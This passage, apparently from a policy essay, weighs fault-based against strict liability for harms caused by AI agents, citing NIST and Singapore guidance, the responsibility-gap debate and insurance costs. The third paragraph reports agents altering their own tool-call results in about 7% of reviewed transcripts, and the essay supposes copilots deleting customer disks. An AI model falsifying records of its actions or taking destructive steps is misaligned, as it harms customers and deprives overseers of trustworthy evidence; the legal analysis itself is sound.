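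NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post by two of the paper's authors, warns that agents using a person's credentials leave gaps in accountability. It also warns against asking for approval too often. Singapore's guidance suggests tracking how often reviewers reject proposals and how quickly they respond. The two projects fit together fairly well, since Singapore's guidance names who should answer for an agent and NIST's project could produce better evidence of what happened. Neither gives the retailer a legal claim, though a court might treat their advice as evidence of reasonable practice.

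### What the proposals really disagree about

Much of the disagreement is about whether anyone could have foreseen the action. Krook describes a "responsibility gap", a term that Andreas Matthias coined in 2004, in which neither the developer nor the user can predict what an autonomous system will do. Blycha and colleagues reply that this kind of harm is now foreseeable, and that an agent's unpredictability is part of the risk a business accepts when it deploys one. Their view is more convincing for compensation. A provider with 12,000 cases a year can estimate how many disks its copilot will delete, and set money aside, without knowing which ones. The gap is more serious in criminal law, where punishment usually requires a guilty mind.

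The proposals also make different assumptions about who can see the logs. Fault-based liability works poorly if only the provider has them, and strict liability is attractive partly because the customer doesn't have to prove fault. The logs can also be wrong. Hua and colleagues cite an investigation of the Hugging Face break-in which found that agents had altered what their tool calls returned in about 7% of the transcripts reviewed. If the customer had its own reliable copy of the logs, it could prove fault more easily, and the choice between fault-based and strict liability would matter less.

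The remaining dispute is whether strict liability would deter useful automation. Blycha and colleagues fear that it would if businesses couldn't manage or insure the risk. Xu (2026), in *The Agent Economy*, worries that companies liable for their agents would control them tightly and limit what they could do. But customers mostly want tight control over a copilot with access to a live database.

The average cost doesn't look prohibitive either. It is $800 a year per customer on this section's assumptions, or $4,800 (8% of the retailer's fee) at the higher rate in the earlier example. The greater danger for a small provider is a single bad update that hits ten clients at once. At $400,000 each, the provider would owe $4 million, more than its annual revenue. That is a good reason to require insurance and to allow a cap on liability, as long as the cap is high enough that inexpensive precautions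 are still worth taking. It doesn't justify protecting every copilot from liability, because a retailer is better off without one that saves it $500 a year and causes $800 a year in expected losses.
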